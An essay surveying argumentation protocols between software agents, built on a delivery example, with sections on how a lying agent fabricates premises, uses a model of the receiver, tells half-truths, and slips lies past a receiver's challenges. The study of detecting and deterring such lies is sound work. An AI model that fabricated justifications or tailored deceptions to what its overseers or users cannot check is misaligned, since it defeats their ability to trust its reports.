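With the count in layer 1, the skeptical receiver has a level-1 argument for ¬w, which the sender's level-2 argument cannot withstand. The receiver can use w to argue against the count, but only with level-2 arguments, and the argument from the count defends itself against those. The receiver therefore rejects w, and with it the case for d. It can still accept w→d, since nothing it knows conflicts with the claim that a part in the warehouse would arrive by Friday.

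If the count is in layer 3, perhaps because the counter often misses a shelf, the sender's argument is the stronger of the two. It therefore defends itself, and the skeptical receiver accepts d.

A cautious receiver looks only for arguments for ¬d. An empty warehouse would remove the sender's reason for d, but it does not prove that the part won't arrive, since the supplier might have it somewhere else. The cautious rule therefore allows the receiver to accept d even when it firmly believes a count showing that the warehouse is empty. In practice the information-seeking protocol may prevent this, because it takes the premises one by one and ends in failure when the receiver cannot accept w.

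However, the cautious rule isn't simply a weaker version of the skeptical one. A receiver may have an argument for ¬d that is stronger than the sender's argument for d, and a still stronger argument that undercuts the one for ¬d. A skeptical receiver can then accept d, but a cautious one cannot, because it compares only the arguments for d and ¬d and ignores any that undercut them.

### Acceptance by default

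The skeptical check lets the receiver test whether the sender's conclusion follows from its premises, whether the premises are consistent with one another, and whether they conflict with something the receiver believes at least as firmly and has no good answer to. A sender that offered only w, without w→d, would fail the first test.

When the receiver knows nothing about a premise, the check does not show whether the premise is true. In the last row of the table, the receiver accepts d because it has nothing that undercuts w. A receiver that had a contrary count and found it weaker would reach the same verdict after testing much more. Even if w lay in layer 9, the receiver would accept d, because an argument that nothing undercuts is acceptable however weak it is.

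This is likely to happen often. Parsons and colleagues observe that receivers that try to ensure the quality of their information can still go wrong when they cannot check it, and that an agent that starts an information-seeking dialogue by definition lacks the information it seeks. The purchasing agent asked about Friday because it did not know the answer. It might know something about the warehouse, but a customer usually knows little about its supplier's stock.

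An honest sender can mislead a skeptical receiver even when they together know enough to see the mistake. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) prove this in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* with a small abstract example, which can be applied to the delivery. Suppose the supplier's agent knows that the coast bridge is closed but not that its lorries need the bridge. The purchasing agent knows that the part cannot arrive by Friday if the bridge is closed, but not that it is closed. Both facts are in layer 1. The sender has no reason to doubt d, and when challenged it states w and w→d. The receiver finds nothing against these and accepts d. It would have rejected d if the sender had mentioned that the bridge was closed, but a challenged sender only has to give its reasons for the claim, and the closure is not one of them.

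In the same paper, Parsons and colleagues show that when a sender has two arguments for the same conclusion, the result can depend on which it states first. In their example, the receiver accepts the conclusion if the sender opens with one argument, but opening with the other reveals a fact that the receiver can use against both. The conclusion then fails even if the sender goes on to state the better argument. The only remedy they could see was to have agents state the support of every argument for a challenged claim, along with every possible next step.

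All this follows from the test's standard, which Parsons and McBurney, in *Logics of Argumentation for Chance Discovery*, describe as a form of rationality in which agents accept only what they cannot refute. A receiver can have no reason to doubt a statement without having a reason to believe it. A delivery scan that shows the part entering the warehouse gives the receiver a reason to believe w that does not come from the sender. A receiver with no information has only the sender's word for w, and the purpose of the challenge was to avoid relying on that.

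Parsons and colleagues also consider a stricter receiver, which accepts only what it is "sure" of, meaning that its argument is stronger than every argument that undercuts it. This receiver accepts nothing that needs another argument to defend it. But an argument that nothing undercuts meets the condition automatically, so the receiver with no information still accepts d. To avoid accepting claims by default, a receiver needs a different kind of rule, for example that it must be able to support each premise from its own knowledge base, without the sender's statements.

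Such a receiver would be well protected, since no premise could get through simply because the receiver was ignorant of the subject. But it would lose most of the benefit of communicating. If it can already support both w and w→d, then d follows from its own beliefs, and the sender has told it nothing new except which beliefs to combine. That can still be useful, since finding the right combination may take a lot of computation.

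Parsons and McBurney give an example of the harm this would do. Agents along a river each control the water in their own district. An agent upstream sees its readings rise, expects a flood, and wants an agent downstream to release water from a dam. The downstream agent has no sign of high water in its own district. If it insisted on evidence of its own, it would open the dam only once the flood had arrived. Here it seems better to accept the warning by default, because an unnecessary release of water probably does less harm than a flood.

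But the receiver doesn't have to treat all accepted statements alike. Parsons and McBurney suggest grading a claim by the arguments agents have made so far. A claim is "plausible" once someone has argued for it from consistent premises, "probable" if nobody has attacked it, and "accepted" if someone has attacked or undercut every attack on it. On this scale, the unopposed claim about Friday is probable. A receiver could act on a "probable" claim when a mistake would do little harm, such as by reserving a slot at its loading bay, and require an "accepted" one before it cancels an order with another supplier. These grades still depend only on what agents have said, and agents that know nothing about the warehouse will have no attack to make.

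Another option is to allow only premises that an agent can test. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) presents a system in which agents argue over who has right of way. Every argument except the opening claim to right of way has a verifier function, which takes the agent and the situation and returns true or false. An agent may use an argument such as "I am an ambulance" only if its verifier returns true. However, Raymond and colleagues warn that "demonstrably true" in their system means only that the statement is true according to one agent's own knowledge, which may be wrong or incomplete.

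The design was tried in a computer game in which agents compare properties such as rank, which the game shows on screen, so a receiver can test the sender's reason directly. Default acceptance becomes rarer when both sides can see the evidence, but the purchasing agent cannot see into the warehouse to check a reason this way.

### The cost of the check

The check can also take a very long time. Parsons and colleagues worked out how hard its parts are to compute when knowledge bases use full propositional logic, where statements can freely combine "and", "or", "not" and "if".

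| Question for the agent | Complexity | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Does h follow from Σ? | co-NP-complete | One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it may mean going through every combination of true and false |
| Does Σ contain a consistent support for h? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The agent has to search the subsets of Σ, and each candidate needs such a confirmation |
| Does any argument from Σ undercut (H, h)? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The same search, for arguments that deny a premise in H |
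| Is the support H minimal? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | The agent has to rule out every smaller consistent subset |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of the form "is there a choice such that something holds in all cases?", and Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would remain as hard as an NP-complete one even if the agent could get instant answers to every NP-complete question, such as whether a formula can be true.

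To prove the result in the second row, Parsons and colleagues build a knowledge base that contains both "x is true" and "x is false" for each of several variables. Picking a consistent subset then means picking a value for each of these variables. Finding a support for h means finding values that make h true whatever values the remaining variables take, which is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

The sender's answer to a challenge saves the receiver one of these searches by supplying a support for d. The receiver only has to check that {w, w→d} is consistent and implies d, which is trivial for two short premises. But it still has to look for undercuts in everything it knows, and the sender's answer does little to narrow that search. In the worst case, a receiver with 30 beliefs has to consider about 1.07 billion subsets of them. A skeptical receiver may also have to look for arguments that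 undercut the undercuts, so Parsons and colleagues conclude that acceptability is harder to establish than the cautious receiver's condition.

Checking minimality is easier than the hardness result suggests if the receiver checks consistency first. The proof of that result uses a set H that contradicts itself. If H is consistent, so is every subset of it, and the receiver only has to leave out each premise in turn and see whether the conclusion still follows. For {w, w→d}, that takes two tests.

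These are worst-case results, and a knowledge base about stock and deliveries may be far from the worst case, but an agent that has to reply within a second can't count on that. Parsons and colleagues trace the difficulty to the computational complexity of proof in propositional logic and suggest simpler languages. They name only Horn clauses, which are facts, rules of the form "if these things hold, then that holds", and statements that certain things cannot all hold together. An agent can prove conclusions from Horn clauses in polynomial time. All the statements in the delivery example are Horn clauses, but "The part is in the warehouse or on the van" would not be, because it gives two possibilities without specifying which is true.

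With Horn clauses, the receiver can quickly check whether a given subset of its beliefs undercuts the stated reasons, but it may still have to go through many subsets to find one that does. The complexity of this search drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP. In 2003, Parsons and colleagues left the trade-off between speed and expressiveness to future work.

Raymond and colleagues avoid the search for undercuts by having the designer list all the possible arguments, and which attack which, in advance. The agents then only have to run the verifiers. The designer can also restrict the list to arguments whose verifiers run in polynomial time. This works for traffic rules, where the possible reasons are few and known beforehand. It would be harder to list every reason a supplier might give for a late or early delivery.

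### Updating beliefs after the dialogue

The test settles whether the receiver accepts d in this dialogue, but not what it should go on believing afterwards. Parsons and Sklar, in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, hold an agent's beliefs fixed while it talks and compare four ways to update them at the end. The receiver could:

- W1: add everything in the sender's commitment store;
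- W2: add the premises of every argument that has become acceptable through the dialogue;
- W3: add the conclusion of every argument that has become acceptable through the dialogue;
- W4: replace any belief whose negation has become acceptable with that negation.

They judge W1 to W4 by two criteria. The stricter one requires the receiver to add exactly the statements that are acceptable after the dialogue but were not before it. The looser one requires the receiver to be able to rebuild every argument that was acceptable at the end of the dialogue. W3 meets both. It stores the premises of acceptable arguments as well as their conclusions, because each premise is itself the conclusion of a small acceptable argument. W1 and W2 meet only the looser criterion, since W1 also stores statements the receiver rejected and W2 can leave out conclusions such as d. W4 meets neither, because it ignores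 subjects on which the receiver had no view.

In the delivery example, a receiver with the count in layer 1 should add w→d but neither w nor d. Under W1, it would also store w, which it had just rejected. A receiver with no information about the warehouse should add w, w→d and d.

W3 is less satisfactory when the receiver has a weak count. After accepting w, the receiver still has a and a→¬w in its knowledge base, and the three contradict one another. It should give up at least one of the two old beliefs, but both lie in layer 3, so neither is acceptable any longer and the receiver can't tell which is false. W3 only adds statements, so both stay. Parsons and Sklar acknowledge, for a related case, that an agent might want to remove beliefs as well, and leave this for later.

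A more serious problem for a receiver that wants to verify what it hears is that W3 does not record where a belief came from. Suppose the supplier's stock record is wrong and the part is not in the warehouse. The purchasing agent, which had no information, now stores w beside its own observations. If a haulier's agent later says truthfully that the warehouse is empty, the purchasing agent may use w to reject this. It can also repeat d to other agents and give w as its reason, and those that know nothing about the warehouse will accept it too. A builder can limit this by storing the source's name with each accepted premise, so that the receiver can withdraw everything that depends on w if w turns out to be false.

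Parsons and Sklar prove that, under certain conditions, the knowledge bases of two agents converge over many dialogues. Each agent has to explain its disagreements instead of just rejecting what it hears, the agents have to take up new subjects, and neither may get stuck on contradictory beliefs of equal strength. But convergence doesn't guarantee that what the agents agree on is true. If the stock record is wrong and the purchasing agent has no information that contradicts it, both agents will accept the error.

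### Who decides how strong a premise is

The sender's premises have so far been in layer 2, although nobody has decided that they belong there. Parsons and colleagues assume that both agents agree on the layers and that the layers do not change, and they call this a very restrictive assumption. It matters a lot in the delivery example, because moving the count from layer 1 to layer 3 changes the skeptical receiver's verdict even though the statements stay the same.

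In an open system, someone has to assign the layers. If the sender assigns them, it can put all its premises in layer 1, and a receiver with its count in layer 2 would then accept d where it would otherwise have rejected it. If the receiver assigns them, it has to estimate how reliable the sender is. The FIPA standard left this same judgment to the receiver's trust in the sender, and the challenge was supposed to make the receiver rely less on that trust. Parsons and colleagues point to separate work on combining different preference orders and on adjusting beliefs to the reliability of the agents they came from, but their results on acceptance don't include either.

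Fixed layers also limit what the agents can argue about. The supplier's agent may know that counts at this warehouse are often wrong. This is a reason to give yesterday's count less weight, but it does not prove that the count was wrong, and the system does not let the sender move a belief into a lower layer. Parsons and colleagues note that their kind of persuasion works by supplying new information and cannot handle an agent that already knows all the facts but comes to weigh them differently.

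A suspicious receiver might put everything the supplier's agent says into the bottom layer. Any contrary count would then be enough for the receiver to reject w, even a count in the bottom layer, since a tie goes against the sender. But a receiver with no count would still accept d, because nothing undercuts w. Its suspicion would make a difference only later, if better evidence about the warehouse led it to reject the weakly held w.

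## What a lying sender can get past the check

So far the supplier's agent has been honest. Now suppose it knows that the part is still at the manufacturer's and cannot arrive by Friday, but asserts d, "the part arrives by Friday", because it wants the order. The protocols of Parsons and colleagues do not allow a sender to invent its reasons, because an agent must draw every premise from what it believes or has heard. *When is it okay to lie?* by Sklar, Parsons and Davies changes the rules to allow invented reasons.

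They had useful lies in mind, such as a teacher offering a class a wrong solution so that the students object and explain the right one, or a car buyer understating what she can pay. But their model fits the supplier's agent equally well.

### The fabricated set

Let K be the sender's knowledge base and CS the receiver's commitment store, and write Acc(X) for the acceptable arguments that the sender can build from the statements in X. An honest sender may assert p only if Acc(K ∪ CS) contains an argument for p. Sklar and colleagues give the liar a further set, J, of statements that it does not believe but keeps ready to justify its lies. It may assert a lie q if two conditions hold:

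- Acc(K ∪ CS) contains an argument for ¬q, so the sender could not assert q as a truth;
- Acc(K ∪ CS ∪ J) contains an argument for q, so it has something to say when the receiver asks why.

The supplier's agent needs only one statement in J, which is w, "the part is in the warehouse". It correctly believes w→d, that a part in the warehouse arrives by Friday. When the purchasing agent challenges d, the liar answers with {w, w→d}, as the honest supplier's agent did.

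Sklar and colleagues considered a separate message type for lies but dropped the idea, because every message shows its type and the receiver would know that "lie(d)" was a lie. A liar therefore sends an ordinary assertion, which changes the commitment stores just as an honest one would. The lie differs from an honest assertion only in its precondition, which the receiver cannot observe.

They distinguish direct from indirect lies. In a direct lie, the sender has a stronger argument for the opposite of what it asserts. The supplier's agent lies directly about Friday, because it knows the part cannot arrive by then. In an indirect lie, the sender has an argument for its assertion but believes one of the premises less strongly than that premise's negation. For example, a supplier's agent might have no firm view about Friday, an old stock list that includes the part, and a newer count that doesn't.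 If it asserts that the part will arrive by Friday (d) based on the old list, it may turn out to be right, but it disbelieves its own reason. If the receiver challenges d, the agent has to assert that the part is in stock (w), which is a direct lie. The challenge thus puts a falsehood on the public record, although the receiver can't tell.

A barefaced lie is one that the sender puts into J as its own justification. For example, when asked why the part will arrive by Friday, the sender repeats that it will. The information-seeking protocol allows this answer because a statement may serve as its own support. A receiver that knows nothing about the delivery has no argument against ({d}, d) and will accept it. A barefaced lie also gives the receiver only one statement to check. The receiver could refuse any support that repeats the claim, which would force a liar to invent at least one more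 premise. But it would then also reject an honest sender that saw something happen and has nothing else to cite.

The condition on J tests the fabricated support against the sender's beliefs and the receiver's public statements, but the success of the lie depends on the receiver's private knowledge. The supplier's agent has an excellent argument against w, but this doesn't endanger the lie if the purchasing agent doesn't have that argument too. J may also meet the condition and the lie still fail at once, because the purchasing agent has a count from that morning. Sklar and colleagues recognise this in their prose, though not in their formula, when they write that a lie goes undetected as long as the listener "has no way to uncover the falsehood on which the lie is based".

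### What a lie costs the sender

A liar takes on more obligations as the conversation continues. If the purchasing agent challenges w, the supplier's agent may reply that Monday's stock record lists the part, and then that a clerk checked the record. Each answer is another false commitment that the purchasing agent may be able to refute, and the purchasing agent may still reject d.

An accepted lie can also conflict with what the sender wants to say later. On Thursday the supplier's agent may want to explain the delay by truthfully saying that the manufacturer ships on Monday, but its own record now contains the claim that the part is in the warehouse. Sklar and colleagues therefore give each lie a lifetime, which starts when the sender first tells it and ends when the sender retracts it and removes it from J.

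A sender has more to keep track of when it tells different lies to different listeners. The supplier's agent may tell the factory that the part is in the warehouse and tell another customer that the manufacturer has stopped making it, to sell a more expensive replacement. Sklar and colleagues have the sender keep a separate set of lies for each listener, so that it never defends itself to one customer with a story it told only to the other. The two customers may still compare what they were told. The sender can guard against this by telling everyone the same lie, but that gives more listeners a chance to recognise it as false.

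It is hard to say how much these burdens deter a liar. The supplier's agent can stop inventing reasons at any point and repeat a premise. A sender that deals with each customer only once has little need to stay consistent afterwards. Sklar and colleagues planned to implement the model and measure when lying is useful, but their paper reports no experiment.

They also argue that lying may save work. An honest sender has to find an acceptable argument among its beliefs, which is much harder computationally than checking that a statement is consistent with them. They infer that building J is in general no harder than this search, and that in the short term inventing an argument for a lie may be considerably easier than finding one for a truth. They call this evident but do not prove it. The inference seems right for short supports, since the supplier's agent can write down w without searching.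 Its difficulty is guessing what the purchasing agent knows, which it can't learn by computing more.

Longer lies can be automated too. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* treats lying and other kinds of dishonesty as forms of abduction, the search for assumptions that would explain a given conclusion. It shows how logic programs can carry out this reasoning.

### Why the receiver cannot tell a good lie from the truth

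If the fabricated premises fit what the receiver knows, a challenge cannot reveal the lie. The argument has three steps.

1. The receiver's verdict depends only on its knowledge base, the public record, the sender's messages and the strength it assigns to each premise.
2. For any consistent fabricated support, there could be an honest sender that believes every premise in it and would send the same messages.
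3. The receiver would have the same information in both cases, so it would reach the same verdict.

Even the strictest acceptance attitude cannot separate a liar from an honest sender with the same story, because a rule that rejects one also rejects the other. The same is true when a lie fails. The receiver rejects a premise that conflicts with what it knows, but it would also reject that premise from an honest sender whose stock record was wrong. In either case, the receiver judges the premises and cannot tell whether the sender is sincere.

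The purchasing agent that knows nothing about the warehouse accepts d on the basis of {w, w→d} whether the part is on the shelf or at the manufacturer's. If it asks why w is true, an honest sender and a liar can both cite Monday's stock record. A purchasing agent with a correct but weakly held count showing an empty warehouse also accepts d, because the sender's premises outweigh the count.

The second step relies on an honest sender being possible, but such a sender may be unlikely. If honest suppliers nearly always give a shelf number and liars seldom do, a missing shelf number is evidence of a lie. Judging this requires statistics about past senders, which the logical check doesn't use, and liars can learn to give shelf numbers. The purchasing agent will also know by Friday evening that d was false, although the supplier's agent can still claim an honest mistake.

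Requiring the premises to fit what the receiver knows is more promising for the receiver. A liar can't see the receiver's knowledge base, so each premise it invents is another that might conflict with it.

### How much a passed check is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this chance is worth. Suppose that each fabricated premise clashes with the receiver's knowledge with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A lie that rests on n fabricated premises then survives with probability 0.8ⁿ. Suppose also that 70% of assertions are honest and that honest ones pass the check 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an assertion is honest, given that it passed, is

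0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × s)

where s is the probability that a lie survives.

| Fabricated premises | Probability that the lie survives | Probability that a passing assertion is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Any number, if the sender knows what the receiver knows | 1.00 | 0.69 |

If a lie involves one fabricated premise, as in the delivery example, a pass raises the receiver's trust only from 0.70 to 0.73. If it involves ten, a pass raises trust to 0.95. When the sender knows what the receiver knows, a pass slightly lowers trust, because every lie passes and one honest assertion in twenty fails. A failed check would then prove that the sender was honest, so a receiver that punished failures would punish only honest senders.

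This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the supplier's agent invents ten statements about one warehouse, the purchasing agent may well be able to refute either several of them or none. In the extreme case, it knows the warehouse with probability 0.2 and otherwise knows nothing about it. Ten fabricated premises then pass the check as often as one, so trust after a pass stays at 0.73.

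The table also assumes that honest senders pass equally often however many premises they give. But an honest premise can also fail, because it may clash with a mistaken belief the receiver holds. If each honest premise fails with probability 0.05, the receiver would reject 40% of honest assertions backed by ten premises. A pass would still justify a trust of 0.93.

Finally, the liar partly controls how many premises it fabricates. It can keep its story short, tell a barefaced lie, or mix in true premises, which add no risk unless the receiver holds a mistaken belief that contradicts them. The receiver benefits from long supports only if it can make the sender give them. The most important assumption, however, is that the liar invents its premises without knowing what the receiver knows.

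### Lies chosen with a model of the receiver

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceptive sender with a theory of mind, meaning a set of beliefs about what the receiver believes. The sender uses these beliefs to simulate how the receiver would respond to each possible answer.

In the delivery example, the supplier's agent wants the purchasing agent to believe d and knows that the purchasing agent already believes w→d. The purchasing agent asks whether the part is in the warehouse. The supplier's agent then does the following.

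1. It imagines answering "no". The purchasing agent would have no way to derive d, so this answer does not serve its purpose.
2. It imagines answering "yes". The purchasing agent would combine w with w→d and conclude d.
3. It estimates the chance that this lie would succeed by multiplying three numbers: the receiver's trust in it, its own skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its model of the receiver.
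4. It lies if the estimate reaches its threshold, and otherwise answers truthfully.

In a worked case, Sarkadi and colleagues set trust at 0.4 and the other two values at 0.8, which gives an estimate of about 0.26. That is enough for a reckless deceiver, which needs only 0.25 to lie, but a cautious one needs 0.75 and so tells the truth.

The cautious deceiver's truthful answer can still deceive. Sarkadi and colleagues pair this deceiver with a distrustful receiver, which believes an answer only if its trust is at least 0.75 and otherwise believes the opposite. Told truthfully that the warehouse is empty, this receiver concludes that the part is there and will arrive by Friday. The reckless deceiver's lie would have led it to the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that sceptical agents can help deceivers without the deceivers making any effort. But the result depends on treating distrust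 as belief in the opposite, and suspecting that an answer is a lie is weak evidence that the opposite is true. A receiver that merely declined to accept the answer would have avoided the mistake.

They also note that a deceiver with a fully accurate model of the receiver would succeed in every scenario. This result follows from how they built their own model and doesn't show how often real agents could succeed. They worked through the combinations of profiles and trust levels analytically and showed how to implement the sender in Jason, an extension of AgentSpeak.

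Their receiver asks a question and never demands reasons. If the receiver did demand them, the sender would have to simulate the whole check, searching its model of the receiver's knowledge for undercuts to every support it considers. This search is as hard for the sender as for the receiver, and the lie could still fail if the model has a gap. But the dialogue itself helps the sender, because the receiver's commitment store is public and a receiver that challenges only what it cannot accept reveals its doubts. After a few exchanges about warehouse stock, the supplier's agent may have a fair idea of which stories the purchasing agent can refute. A receiver that also challenged claims it had no reason to doubt would reveal less.

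### Dishonesty without invented premises

A sender may also mislead with premises it believes. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, gives the example of a fictional bank, Hortis, and three arguments about it:

- A: Hortis is close to bankruptcy because of its mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will save Hortis, because the finance minister promised to.
- C: Not even the state has enough money to save Hortis.

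C attacks B, and B attacks A. Bob knows all three arguments, so he accepts A and C and rejects B. Alex knows only A, so he believes the bank is about to fail. Bob wants Alex to think the bank is safe, so he truthfully tells him B, that the minister promised on television to save it. Alex now has A and B but not C, so he changes his mind.

A challenge makes things worse here. If Alex asks Bob how he knows about the promise, Bob can point to the broadcast, and Alex can watch it and trust Bob more. A sender has to give reasons only for what he asserted, so Bob doesn't have to mention C, which is a reason against what he wants Alex to infer. Bob leaves C out because he knows why it matters, whereas an honest supplier's agent could leave out the closed coast bridge because it did not know that the closure mattered.

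Bob could go further under the weaker assertion rule of the 2002 protocols, which requires only an argument for the claim, however weak. He could assert outright that the state will save Hortis and cite the minister's promise. This would be a direct lie by Sklar and colleagues' definition, but Bob could tell it without a fabricated set.

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines such cases in a logic of belief, intention and communication. In the table, s is the sender and r is the receiver. Bₛσ means that s believes σ, Cσ means that s communicates σ to r, and IₛBᵣσ means that s intends r to believe σ.

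| Kind | Definition | What the receiver gets by asking why |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cσ ∧ Bₛ¬σ ∧ IₛBᵣσ | Reasons that may be fabricated |
| Bullshit | Cσ ∧ ¬Bₛσ ∧ ¬Bₛ¬σ | Reasons the sender may have no view on |
| Withholding information | ¬Cσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ Iₛ¬Bᵣσ | Nothing, because there is no assertion to challenge |
| Half-truth | The sender sincerely asserts σ, expects the receiver to infer δ from it, wants this, believes ¬δ and keeps ¬δ to itself | Reasons for σ that the sender may well believe |

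Their example of a half-truth is John, who wants to marry Mary and tells her he has a permanent position at a company. She infers that his income is stable, but he knows the company is nearly bankrupt and doesn't mention it. His statement meets their definition of sincere communication, so even a perfect test of whether he believes what he says would not expose him. Mary would learn more by asking about the company's finances than by asking why he thinks the job is permanent.

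Sakama and colleagues also propose maxims for dishonest agents, which should lie as little as possible and never lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth will do. They give both moral and self-interested reasons for these maxims. A smaller lie leaves the liar freer in what it can say afterwards. It is also less likely to be discovered, which agrees with the survival figures above. A prudent sender will therefore prefer the kind of dishonesty that a receiver's challenges are least able to expose.

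Heidenreich (2016) reviewed definitions of this kind in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* and found an earlier version of Sakama and colleagues' account of lying the most comprehensive, partly because it includes the intention to deceive. Caminada's simpler definition, like the one used here, requires only that the speaker disbelieve the statement. The difference matters little to a receiver, because it can't observe the speaker's beliefs or intentions.

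Bullshit is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Caminada explains it by incentives. A financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to push particular products, and so to lie or deceive. An adviser paid by the hour needs to appear knowledgeable but doesn't care what the client believes about the products, and real expertise takes time and money to acquire.

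A challenge can do more against this kind of dishonesty if the receiver knows some counterarguments. Caminada measures knowledge by how well an agent can defend its position. In one example, Alex and Bob both say that Hortis will fail, but only Bob has an answer when someone raises the minister's promise as a counterargument. A client who knows one small part of an adviser's field can question the adviser on that part and use the answers to judge the rest. The adviser's best response is to find out what clients are likely to know. Caminada describes a magazine that opened an article with a "Chinese saying" that many Western readers wrongly believe is real. He doubts that the magazine would have dared to use a fake English saying.

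In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) applied the three categories to languages for programming agents. In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) examined how these categories evolve in societies of agents.

### When hiding or inventing arguments does not pay

If a receiver cannot detect a good lie, a designer can try to remove the reason for telling it. Rahwan and Larson apply mechanism design to argumentation, which means choosing rules under which self-interested agents do best by behaving as the designer wants, for example by telling the truth. In their setting, each agent privately holds some arguments, all agents submit arguments at the same time, and a fixed rule decides which to accept. The rule they study most, grounded semantics, computes the least fixed point described earlier.

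Such a mechanism is strategy-proof if submitting exactly the arguments one holds is a dominant strategy. Rahwan and Larson define a dominant strategy as one that maximises the agent's utility whatever the other agents do. An honest agent then doesn't need to guess what the others know or whether they are rational.

In Rahwan and Larson's early work, each agent wanted as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, and it could hide arguments but not invent them. Grounded semantics was strategy-proof there only under restrictions on which arguments attack which. Their later paper, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, covers the more realistic case of an agent that wants one "focal" argument accepted, and gives the first analysis of agents that can lie.

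The Hortis example shows why restrictions are necessary. Suppose Bob's focal argument is B, that the state will save the bank. If he submits everything he holds, C defeats B, but if he hides C and nobody else has it, B is accepted. Charles, who knows only A and B, would gain nothing by hiding either argument if he wanted the same result, since neither counts against B. Hiding can therefore help an agent only if it holds something that attacks its focal argument or an argument that helps defend it. If no agent holds such an argument, the designer need not worry about hiding.

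Making it pointless to invent arguments takes much more. Bob could submit C and still win by inventing D, "a foreign government has promised Hortis a loan", which attacks C and so rescues B. To rule this out, the designer has to ensure that no argument an agent lacks could help its focal argument. This might be possible in a system like that of Raymond and colleagues, where the designer lists all the arguments in advance and a verifier tests each one before an agent can use it. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, later studied when honesty benefits an agent under preferred semantics, which accepts sets of arguments that defend themselves and cannot grow any larger without losing that property. But changing how the rule selects arguments does not stop an agent from submitting one it has made up.

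In an open system, a sender can state any premise. The supplier's agent wins the order by inventing w, because the purchasing agent has nothing to contradict it with. Under the same rule, a supplier's agent that truthfully reported an empty warehouse would lose the order.

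## Choosing which reasons to demand when only some can be checked

The purchasing agent could expose the lie about the warehouse by calling the warehouse manager. It can't check every premise from every supplier this way, so it has to choose which reasons to ask for and which to check. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s. In their models, a sender who knows some facts sends a message, and a receiver then makes a decision that affects both.

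### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Frechette (2017) presents two classic models as variations on this structure that differ in whether the receiver can verify the sender's claims. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the receiver cannot verify any claims, and sending a message does not directly affect the sender's payoff. Economists call this cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose the part will arrive in 0 to 10 days, with every time equally likely. The purchasing agent wants to plan for the day it arrives, and the supplier's agent wants it to plan for one day earlier. If the purchasing agent believed exact dates, the supplier's agent would always give a date one day too early.

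But the supplier has no reason to lie if it may say only "soon", meaning within seven days, or "late". The purchasing agent then plans for the average of the range it is told, day 3.5 or day 8.5. A supplier whose part arrives on day 7 wants the agent to plan for day 6, which is halfway between the two, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers "soon" for an earlier delivery and "late" for a later one. If the supplier wanted the factory to plan at least 2.5 days too early, no such pair of messages would remove its reason to lie.

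The supplier's agent in the last section wants the order whatever the truth is. If some message won the order, every supplier would send it, so the purchasing agent would learn nothing from it.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who cannot make false claims but may withhold true ones. Suppose each supplier delivers 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100% of its orders on time, with each rate equally likely. Each has an audited record of its rate, which it can show or withhold, and wants the purchasing agent to think its rate is high. If no supplier showed its record, the purchasing agent would expect a rate of 80% from each. A supplier with 90 or 100% therefore gains by showing its record, and the purchasing agent then expects a lower rate from the suppliers that withhold theirs.

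| Suppliers that show their record | Average rate of the silent suppliers |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 90 and 100% | 70% |
| 80, 90 and 100% | 65% |
| 70, 80, 90 and 100% | 60% |

At each step, the best of the silent suppliers does better by showing its record than by being taken for average. In the end, only the worst supplier has nothing to gain from showing its record, and the purchasing agent assumes that a silent supplier's record is 60%. Economists call this process unravelling.

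This suggests a use for the reply U, which lets a sender in the information-seeking protocol refuse to answer without giving a reason. If the receiver knows that the sender has the answer, and which answer the sender would want to hide, it can treat U as that answer.

However, the receiver has to be sure that the sender has the information. Suppose half of the suppliers keep no record, and that these too average 80%. Once every supplier that can prove a rate of 80% or more has done so, the silent ones average about 76%. A supplier with a record of 70% now does better by staying silent, because the purchasing agent can't tell it from the suppliers without records.

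Unravelling also requires the receiver to draw the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their decisions, so senders benefited from withholding unfavourable information.

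A VoxEU article concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A builder has an easier task, since a program can assign the worst value to a missing record. But the builder still has to find out which senders have a record to show.

### When another sender can refute the claim

Most senders can prove some of what they say but not all of it. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study a receiver that hears several informed senders in turn, each with its own interests and limited means of proof. They look for inference rules that lead the receiver to the whole truth even if it knows very little about the senders' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is needed if the receiver knows that the senders want different decisions.

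A simple case shows why conflict helps. The part will arrive on some day from Monday to Friday. The supplier's agent wants the purchasing agent to expect it early, and a competitor's agent wants it to expect the part late. Neither can prove the true day, but the competitor can prove that a false day is false, for instance with a shipping notice. The purchasing agent adopts this rule:

1. Ask the supplier's agent for the day.
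2. Ask the competitor's agent whether it can refute the answer.
3. If it can't, believe the supplier's agent. If it can, expect the part on Friday.

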